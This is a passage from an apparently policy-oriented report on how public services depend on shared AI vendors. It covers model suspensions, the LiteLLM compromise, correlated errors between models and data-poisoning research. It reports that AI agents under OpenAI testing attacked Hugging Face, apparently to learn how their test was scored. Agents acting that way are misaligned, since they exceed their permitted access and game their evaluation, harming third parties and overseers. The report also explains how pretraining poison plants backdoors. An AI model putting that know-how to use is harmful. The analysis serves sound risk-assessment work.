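Automatic upgrades left customers more exposed to the suspension. A service that always called Anthropic's latest model could have moved to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to rely on it, then stopped working when Fable 5 was suspended. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search for every connection to the two models, including those through other suppliers' products. It also warned against rerouting requests to another model without checking whether data rules, promises to customers or testing requirements called for a fresh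 review. Companies can finish these checks much more easily before a suspension than during one.

Governments outside the United States also had to consider jurisdiction. Chatham House noted reports that OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 soon afterwards at the US government's request. A British department could have protected itself by using an older American model, as long as Washington did not object to that model. To protect itself from American decisions in general, it would have needed a vendor and a host in another jurisdiction.

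### What the United States withheld from Britain

Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, has gone further, saying that White House decisions to block Anthropic and OpenAI from sharing tools with the UK exposed Britain's dependence. She didn't say which decisions she meant in the remarks carried by The Straits Times. The June order fits her description for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. The closest match for both companies is a request that became public in September 2026, but it was narrower than her words suggest.

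Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before release. A senior American official defended the request to Politico, saying it had been the policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

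The best first-hand evidence of the effect is a letter to a parliamentary committee from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. He acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's latest model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to certain American organisations. He also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AISI asked two vendors for models and lacked one vendor's model. It doesn't establish that Washington forced Anthropic to withhold that model, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said the company's reasons were unconfirmed.

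The request concerned a testing agency, and there is no sign that any British department lost a tool because of it. The danger to public services is indirect, because a department that buys a model AISI couldn't examine has to rely more on tests by the vendor and the US government. Adding a second American vendor does little to reduce this dependence, because the request covered both vendors. AISI could test models from developers in other countries without Washington's consent, but that wouldn't tell a department whether the American model it used was safe.

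### Attacks on shared software and hosts

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets an application call many vendors' models through one interface. In March 2026, attackers published malicious releases of it on the public index for Python software. The releases were available for only hours and were designed to steal passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them. The harm could last longer, since a stolen key works until its owner cancels it.

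A department that used LiteLLM to switch between three vendors would have sent its requests to all three through the malicious code. The bad release did not itself change any vendor's weights, because LiteLLM only passes requests to models. But using several vendors made the theft more useful to the attacker, since the gateway might hold a key for each one. A separate second gateway with its own keys would have limited the loss. Staying on a fixed version and examining each update before installing it would also have helped, at lower cost.

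The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face affected a different shared component, a website where developers publish open-weight models and datasets for others to download. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes the attack to AI agents that OpenAI was testing. An agent is a model that carries out tasks through software tools with little supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

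METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. If so, they had no obvious reason to alter models that other people had published, but confirming that every hosted file is intact would still require comparing the files with copies known to be clean. Neither account of the agents' behaviour is evidence that a public service ran an altered model.

A service that had already downloaded its model could keep running during a problem at Hugging Face, but one that downloaded the files again at each restart might not. To guard against this kind of failure, a department needs a second source for the same model and a trusted record of what the files should contain. Buying a different vendor's model helps less if both vendors distribute their weights through the same site.

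### A hospital model and a security update

The Epic Sepsis Model is older and much simpler than a language model. It scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. Many American hospitals use Epic's patient-record software, and hundreds adopted the sepsis model as part of it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The result in Michigan was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own figures.

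At the alert level examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model did catch 183 patients whom doctors had not treated in time, which is a benefit, but a small one for so many alerts.

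Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the sepsis model before relying on it. In 2022 it released a revised version, with a different definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' records. Local training gives hospitals somewhat different models from the same vendor, so a quirk of the original training data need not affect all of them, though a mistake in the shared design still could.

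The Michigan study shows how long a widely used model can go without a rigorous public check by an outsider. It doesn't show that the model failed equally badly in every hospital or that it failed the same kinds of patient. A second model with a different lineage might have revealed the problem earlier if hospitals had compared both models' scores with patient outcomes. But each hospital could also have found the weakness by testing the one model it had, which would have been cheaper.

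On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells security software that watches computers for attacks, sent a faulty update to Windows machines. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many wouldn't restart until someone repaired them by hand. CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows installations were back online ten days later.

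Those machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. The disruption was large because airlines, hospitals, emergency call centres and other important organisations had chosen the same product. In England, many GP surgeries lost access to the system they used for appointments and patient records. A supplier's overall market share is therefore a poor measure of public risk if critical services all depend on that supplier.

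The faulty CrowdStrike update affected only Windows computers running the company's security software, not Apple or Linux computers. A hospital that used two security products on separate groups of machines could have kept some of them running. But sending the update to a few machines first would also have exposed the mistake, without a second supplier, and CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases for such files. The same precaution would help when an AI vendor changes a hosted model for all its customers at once. A department that can keep the old version while it tests the new one on part of its work has some protection even with a single vendor.

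### No confirmed case of a poisoned model

There is no publicly confirmed case in which a poisoned production model harmed several public services. In the cases above, no one established that an attacker had corrupted a model's training data or weights and thereby caused public services to give wrong answers or make wrong decisions.

The LiteLLM case shows that attackers can compromise a component that many AI services share. The target was the software around the models, so the case provides no evidence about how poisoned models behave. The Hugging Face breach shows that attackers can also reach a major distributor of models. That is closer to the models themselves, but gaining access to a host is not the same as getting an altered model into use. Propaganda sites written for AI systems are meant to influence what models say, but misleading answers from a chatbot do not prove that a public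 service was damaged.

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic came closest to an official accusation, since it rested partly on a fear that the company might sabotage its own product. Lin found that the justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures it was supposed to support. According to The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the memorandum assumed Anthropic kept access to its models after deployment, a claim the government later abandoned. The appeals court upheld the exclusion under the other statute without finding any malice. Nobody showed that Anthropic had secretly corrupted Claude, though it had openly trained the model to refuse certain uses.

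The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. That is less reassuring about models in general, because serious faults can go unnoticed. A deliberately hidden fault would be harder to find than the failures of Epic's sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of cases in one hospital system, a figure that became public only through an outside study.

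The lack of a confirmed case therefore doesn't show how often poisoning happens. Withdrawals, faulty updates and ordinary design flaws are the failures with a public record, so a department can plan for them using real dates and durations, which the table lists for each case.

| Case | Shared component | Cause | Who was affected | How long | Diversity that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
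| Order against Anthropic, February 2026 | All Claude models | Withdrawal, after a dispute over contract terms | Federal agencies, the Pentagon and its contractors | About four weeks government-wide; the Pentagon's exclusion still stood in late November | A vendor with different terms of use |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | One underlying model sold under two names | Withdrawal, after an export-control order | Anthropic's customers, though some US agencies reportedly kept access | 19 days for Fable 5 | An older model; for foreign governments, also a vendor and host outside US control |
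| US request about AISI, reported September 2026 | New models from two American vendors | Reported request for US testing first | Britain's testing agency; no known loss of a public service | No published end date | Developers in other jurisdictions, for testing only |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Gateway software | Compromise of public releases | Organisations that installed them | Hours, but longer for stolen keys | A separate gateway with its own keys |
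| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Host for models and datasets | Compromise by AI agents under test | Hugging Face; harm to public services not established | Attack lasted from 11 to 13 July | A second source of verified model files |
| Epic Sepsis Model | Prediction model inside patient-record software | Design flaw | Patients and staff, with the failure measured in Michigan | Years, until the 2022 revision | A model of different lineage, or local testing |
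| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Security software on Windows | Faulty update | About 8.5 million machines, including those in hospitals and GP surgeries | 78 minutes to withdraw the file; about ten days for nearly full recovery | Another security product on some machines, or staged updates |

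## How far models from different vendors fail together

A second vendor's model is a defence against design flaws only if it gets right some of the cases that the first model gets wrong. Software engineers' experience with programs written by separate teams suggests caution in expecting models from different companies to make different mistakes. Most buyers would expect this, as the engineers once did of their programs.

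### Programs by separate teams

N-version programming is a method of making software more reliable in which several teams independently write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a small program called the voter compares their outputs and accepts the majority's. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and stayed mostly within safety-critical engineering because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Interest has revived now that language models write code cheaply.

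Multi-version programming relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of one program that programmers at two universities had written from common requirements. They ran every version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level (quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog). They limited that conclusion to the program they had studied. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

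Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate teams might fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program. Let θ be the chance that a version by a randomly chosen team fails on a particular input. Eckhardt and Lee called this function the intensity of coincident errors. For two versions,

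P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both fail if their failures are independent. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, so two teams working separately will fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent.

In an invented example, two models from different vendors check the same benefit claims. Nine claims in ten are easy, and each model gets 5% of them wrong. The tenth is awkward, for example because of irregular self-employed income, and each model gets 55% of those wrong. Each model's overall error rate is therefore 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of claims, but the actual figure is 3.25% (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²). The figure is higher because the same claims are hard for both models, even though neither copied the other or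 learnt from the same data.

The result changes if the teams have to use different methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller (1989), gives each development method its own θ. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose one model is less accurate on claims with self-employed income and the other on a different tenth of claims, such as those involving shared custody. Each still makes errors on 10% of claims overall, but both are wrong on only 0.75%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* describes this as a theoretical possibility, and it depends on knowing which methods lead to difficulty with different things. Small variations are probably not enough, since Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from the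 faults in the 27 programs that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* contrasts teams with "a free hand" and teams that a higher authority requires to differ. AI vendors have a free hand, so no customer can make Google's and OpenAI's models make errors on different claims. A department can, however, pair a language model with something that works differently, such as a program that applies the earnings rules directly, or a caseworker.

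### Putting a number on shared mistakes

Error correlation, usually written ρ, measures how far two models tend to be wrong on the same cases beyond what chance would give. If both have error rate p,

ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The error correlation ρ is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example with self-employed income, ρ is (0.0325 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.25.

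The correlation determines how much a department gains from averaging several models' scores. Averaging N independent scores divides the variance of the error by N. If every pair has correlation ρ, it divides the variance only by

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective number of models is the number of fully independent models that would give the same statistical benefit as the ones a department actually uses. However many models the department adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors.

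| Error correlation | Two models | Three models | Ten models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Shared errors reduce the benefit of a majority vote. Suppose three models each decide yes or no on a claim, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If they err independently, at least two are wrong on 2.8% of claims (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If instead all three share one outcome, right or wrong, with probability 0.6 and otherwise err independently, the vote is wrong on about 7.1% of claims (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2.8%). That is still better than a single model's 10%, but most of the benefit is gone. The error correlation is 0.6, and the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

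Shared failures also make the vote's mistakes harder to spot. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026), an explainer for officials and managers, says that in a monoculture, systemic failure "presents as successful corroboration." With independent models, only about one unanimous answer in 700 is wrong, so staff could safely concentrate on the split votes. With the shared outcomes, about one in 15 is wrong, and 85% of the vote's mistakes are unanimous.

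Error correlation describes the mistakes models share on ordinary cases, when no one is attacking them. It doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to compromise two models at once, which depends on the data, software and access they share. Two models that rarely make the same mistake could still have been trained on the same poisoned document. Models could also share nearly all their mistakes because the same claims are difficult for both, even if an attacker who reached one developer would have no way into the other.

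### What researchers have measured

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It covers the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On Hugging Face it was 42%, against 13% by chance.

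Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only modestly more often than two from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the company, because better models tended to choose the same wrong answers whoever had made them. A Google model and a model from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

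These percentages count only the cases where both models are wrong, so they do not show how often that happens. They could also overstate shared mistakes. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would pick the same one more often than they would by chance. If the answer key contains a mistake, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error.

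Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When 20 firms chose models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if firms had chosen applicants at random. The 20% figure measures how similar the firms' decisions were. Some of that similarity may have been correct, since 20 perfect models would all pick the same quarter and leave 75% of applicants without an interview.

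Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models, a test relevant to any department that plans to have one model check another. This method overrated models less accurate than the grading model, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The overrating was sometimes especially large for models from the same company.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that had already been settled between 2019 and 2025. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. At the average of 0.77, three vendors' models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent models.

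The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro excluded the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation on the other 414 was almost the same, at 0.78. The way he measures error is a more basic problem. He subtracts the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, from the forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore make identical errors, with a correlation of 1, even if they had nothing in common except caution. Some of the 0.77 must come from events that were hard for anyone to foresee. The correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters come from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

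Both studies compare different models, but neither measures how much repeated runs of the same model differ. Such runs don't always agree, because a language model's output is partly random. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compares runs of the same model as well as different models. The researchers gave four small models, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4, pairs of answers to questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and asked which answer was true. The error correlation averaged 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. By the formula, ten runs of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, while ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 would be worth about 2.2.

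That is a real gain from using different models, though far from ten. Adding more copies of a single model did not improve accuracy. In simulated prediction markets where copies of Llama bet on the answers, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether there were 5 copies or 40. One copy working alone scored 70.2%.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity between runs to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards the kinds of answer people prefer. In a model with 70 billion weights, this stage raised the correlation between runs from 0.47 to 0.75, while accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. The experiment compared each model with itself, so it doesn't establish that preference optimisation makes different vendors' models more alike. Begin and colleagues also found that telling ten copies of Llama to take different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, cut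 the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, nearly as low as the 0.40 between different models. They tested this only on questions with two possible answers, and the questions' focus on misconceptions may have raised all the correlations, because the models probably picked up the same popular myths in training.

### Better measures and newer models

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Shashwat Goel and colleagues proposed a measure in 2025, called CAPA, that corrects for this. In outline it is

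(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right, they should agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91%, the corrected score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and, as Kim and colleagues explain, uses the probability each model gave to every option. Goel and colleagues likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

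CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, but a department choosing a backup mainly wants to know about the wrong ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a measure better suited to this. They calculate how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of all cases where at least one of them is wrong. They then correct for chance, using the other models' answers to estimate how likely a model is to choose each wrong answer. This deals with one of the objections to Kim and colleagues' figures.

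Tieman and Markou's study, from September 2026, covers 38 models, including GPT-5.6, Grok models and older ones such as GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered questions from ten benchmarks five times. The researchers wanted to use the way models write to predict which pairs would fail together. They collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the replies in pairs, much as a computer makes a zip file. Two texts take up less space when compressed together if their patterns are similar. The researchers compared the results with those for shuffled versions of the same texts, to remove the effect of two texts merely using the same letters equally often.

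Pairs whose writing differed more in this sense shared fewer mistakes. The average corrected score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs, about a fifth of the total, and 0.086 for a similar share of the most different. Differences in the meaning of the replies predicted almost nothing, with scores of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the most different. The relationship with compression appeared on all ten benchmarks, but it was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning, and it was clearly different from zero on only four. Even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance would produce. A department could use the method to shortlist models, but it would still have to test them.

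Tieman and Markou's scores measure something different from the correlations of 0.40 and 0.77, so they can't be compared directly. But their results do show that shared mistakes persisted in newer models. The other figures come from superseded models. Spiro tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Begin and colleagues' cross-vendor figure comes from models with seven to nine billion weights, and Kim and colleagues used leaderboards of models from the Llama 3 generation and earlier. A buyer in late 2026 shouldn't use any of these figures in a business case as if they described current products.

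If better models keep growing more alike, a second vendor will do less to correct the first, but joint mistakes can still become rarer because each model makes fewer errors. Two models that each err on 20% of cases with a correlation of 0.3 are both wrong on 8.8% of them. If later versions err on 5% with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1%, a drop of almost two-thirds despite the doubled correlation.

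### How much is just hard questions?

Eckhardt and Lee's explanation raises a problem for all these measurements. If two models fail together because a question is hard, they aren't necessarily too alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the results depend on whether such failures count as evidence of similarity. Part of the paper re-examines the data from *Correlated Errors*, which Garg also co-wrote.

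They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts how likely a correct answer is from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. They counted only agreement beyond that prediction as excess. When they allowed difficulty to vary between questions, much of the excess on both leaderboards disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed hardly correlated. The method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every OpenAI model gets wrong looks hard. Once they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models appeared. Similarity is therefore hardest to detect when all the models in a set are alike. Jo and colleagues also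 prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

In the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that seemed to follow their developers and model families more than their strengths in different subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture. On Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the test to work.

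For a public service, this dispute affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the problem. In the example with self-employed income, the overall correlation is 0.25, but it is zero within the easy claims and within the hard claims. Both descriptions are correct, and either way the two models are wrong together on 3.25% of claims. If the cause is difficulty, a third vendor's model is also likely to get the same claims wrong, so the department should send them to a caseworker or clarify its guidance. If the cause is shared lineage, a model with a different lineage might get them right.

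### What training can and can't fix

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer can deliberately reduce shared mistakes. It studies the chance that several yes-or-no classifiers all misjudge the same person. If each classifier learns from its own independent dataset, that chance shrinks rapidly with every classifier added.

More data is expensive, so they examine what is possible with one dataset. They separate two sources of error. Some mistakes come from random choices during training, such as the starting values of the weights, and training again with new random choices may correct them. Others come from the data, and training again on the same data won't help. For the random kind, they prove that retraining works if the learning method is accurate enough on the person concerned and also stable, meaning that with its random choices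 held fixed it nearly always gives her the same answer whichever sample it learns from. With k classifiers, the chance that all fail her is then at most

(2q + √s)ᵏ

where q is one classifier's chance of misjudging her and s is the chance that two samples would give her different answers. The bound falls exponentially as k grows, provided that 2q + √s is less than 1. It holds for most samples, though not all, and stable methods need a great deal of data. Cohen and colleagues themselves recommend simply dividing the data between the classifiers unless a developer needs stability for some other reason.

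No method can make up for people missing from the data. Suppose one claimant in a thousand belongs to a group with unusual but valid claims. A random sample of 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every classifier that learns from it may reject all the group's claims. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 cases and 0.7% with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the data needed must grow in this way whatever the training method.

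The theorems cover classifiers trained from scratch, so they apply most directly to models such as a fraud-scoring model that a department trains on its own records. They have little bearing on two vendors' chatbots, which were pretrained on overlapping parts of the web. Cohen and colleagues list models that share pretrained components as future work.

### Measuring joint errors on an agency's own cases

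Published correlations between models' errors come from exam questions and forecasts, but a department can use its own files to test whether a second model would catch the first one's mistakes. The test doesn't require access to either model's weights.

A test of how often two models fail together should start with a random sample of closed cases, say 1,000, plus extra cases from small groups that the sample might miss. The results for those groups should be kept separate. Caseworkers then establish the right answer for each case without seeing either model's answer. The original decision isn't a safe substitute because it may have been wrong, and successful appeals cover only the people who appealed.

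Staff next run both models on every case, with the same instructions, guidance passages and settings that the live service would use. Running each case several times, as Tieman and Markou did, separates consistent mistakes from occasional ones. The department should also compare the first model with a second run of itself. Otherwise it might credit the new vendor with a benefit it could have had by running the first model twice.

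The results of one run fit in a small table. These numbers are invented.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 840 | 60 |
| Model A wrong | 40 | 60 |

Model A is wrong on 100 cases and model B on 120. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 12 cases, but they are both wrong on 60, which gives an error correlation of 0.49. With a sample of this size, the true rate of joint error could plausibly be between 4.5% and 7.5%. For yes-or-no decisions, the table also shows that if staff reviewed every case on which the models disagreed, they would look at 100 cases and find 40 of A's mistakes. They would miss A's other 60 because both models gave the same wrong answer. Whether finding 40 mistakes is worth a second contract depends on how much harm each mistake does.

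Caseworkers should then read the joint errors and sort them by cause. Some will come from mistakes in the answer key. In others, the search tool may have given both models an out-of-date passage, which a third vendor's model would also have received. To follow Jo and colleagues' advice about baselines, the department can ask caseworkers to grade each case's difficulty without seeing the models' answers, then recalculate the correlation within each grade. It should also include a few models from other families, even ones it doesn't intend to buy, to see whether any succeed where the two candidates fail.

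Comparing written answers takes more judgement than comparing yes-or-no decisions. Two letters can both be wrong for different reasons, so someone has to decide whether they would mislead the claimant in the same way. Jo and colleagues admit that a suitable baseline for free text is still an open question. The department should also repeat the test whenever either vendor changes its model, because the old table describes a pair of models no longer in use.

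Testing can't rule out rare joint failures. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this point about software on which lives depend, where the acceptable failure rate is so low that no practical amount of testing could confirm that programs fail independently. A benefits agency faces the same limit at ordinary scale. If it tests 1,000 random cases and finds no joint errors, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At a million decisions a year, up to about 3,000 people could still get a wrong answer from both models.

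## How poisoned data enters models, and when a second vendor helps

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train a model. A department can run two models on 1,000 closed claims to measure how often they make the same accidental errors, but this test reveals little about poisoning, because an attacker can choose a fault that ordinary claims never trigger. Whether a second vendor protects the department against poisoning depends mostly on where the corrupted data came in.

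Poisoning can do three kinds of damage. General degradation makes a model worse at everything, or at a whole subject, so the benefits assistant gives muddled answers and staff soon notice. A targeted falsehood changes one answer, so the assistant might misstate the savings limit for one benefit but be right about all the others. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, so the model can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

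### Pretraining data and the 250 documents

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, when it learns from a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The developer chooses which pages to keep but does not control what strangers write on them. Every service that uses the model inherits what it learnt, and so does every model that another company builds on it. A fault can last as long as anyone uses that version or a model derived from it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that repairing the fault may require training the model again from scratch.

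Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. This would make large models hard to poison, because 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether an attack's success depends on that share, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase.

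The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 13-billion-weight models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they taught a half-trained model to switch from English to German at a trigger. They conclude that large models may be easier to attack than small ones, because a larger training set offers more places to tamper with while the attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents.

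That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The largest model in the experiment is much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and the figure of 250 might not hold for subtler behaviour, such as misstating one benefit rule to one group of claimants. The experiment also stopped before the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, which might weaken a backdoor. In the German test, further training on clean text weakened the backdoor, though slowly.

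### What later training removes

Two studies from 2026 tested whether poison survives the later stages of training, and their results suggest opposite conclusions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then turned the models into agents that type commands on a computer. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts containing a trigger made of ordinary text that a user's request might include. For a trigger made of a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%. Both figures rose with model size. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability and almost never issued the command without a trigger.

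This behaviour is more worrying than gibberish, but it took far more poisoned documents to produce. By the study's ratios, 0.1% of the text was roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The study supports the claim that backdoors can survive clean training, but it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to plant a complex one.

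Graf and colleagues studied a slant in the model's opinions, which is closer to a targeted falsehood. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose of this text, the largest model preferred the promoted company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Most of the slant was gone after ordinary training as an assistant, when the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models lost more of the slant than smaller ones.

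The trigger may explain why the backdoor lasted and the slant didn't. Clean training never includes the trigger, so a model has little chance to unlearn its response. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and both used small models. A false statement about an obscure benefit rule might also last longer than a preference between aircraft makers if no later training covers that benefit.

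### Two vendors and one web

A second vendor is most useful when the corrupted data belonged to the first vendor alone. If a dishonest employee alters Anthropic's private training files, OpenAI's models are unaffected, and a department that uses both can move its work to OpenAI's models. The protection is weaker if both companies bought data from the same contractor.

Web pages are different, because every vendor can read them. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplied 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open training collection, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Graf and colleagues simulated planting text in the comments below other people's web pages, and traced how much would reach a training collection. They found comments on 3.4% of the archived pages. The planted text survived conversion to plain text on 71.9% of those pages, and 5.5% of the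 surviving pages then passed the quality filters. Multiplied together, these rates give 0.13% of all documents, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. Planted advertisements didn't get in, because their content doesn't appear in the text that the archive stores.

These figures describe one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Differences in filtering could be the main protection that a second vendor offers. Suppose 500 of an attacker's poisoned documents get through vendor A's filters, but only 100 get through vendor B's. In the gibberish experiment, 500 documents were enough to create a backdoor and 100 weren't, so only A's model would have one. If B's filters were as loose as A's, both models would have the backdoor, even if they were trained on more clean text.

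Few developers publish enough about their filtering for a buyer to make this comparison, but the developer of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, does. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the training data, partly by topic, because Russian law suppresses other views on some subjects. The model's developers knew of no earlier model trained this way. Pairing such a model with an American one would give a department some diversity of training data, although a filter aimed at Russian propaganda wouldn't catch a false claim about housing benefit.

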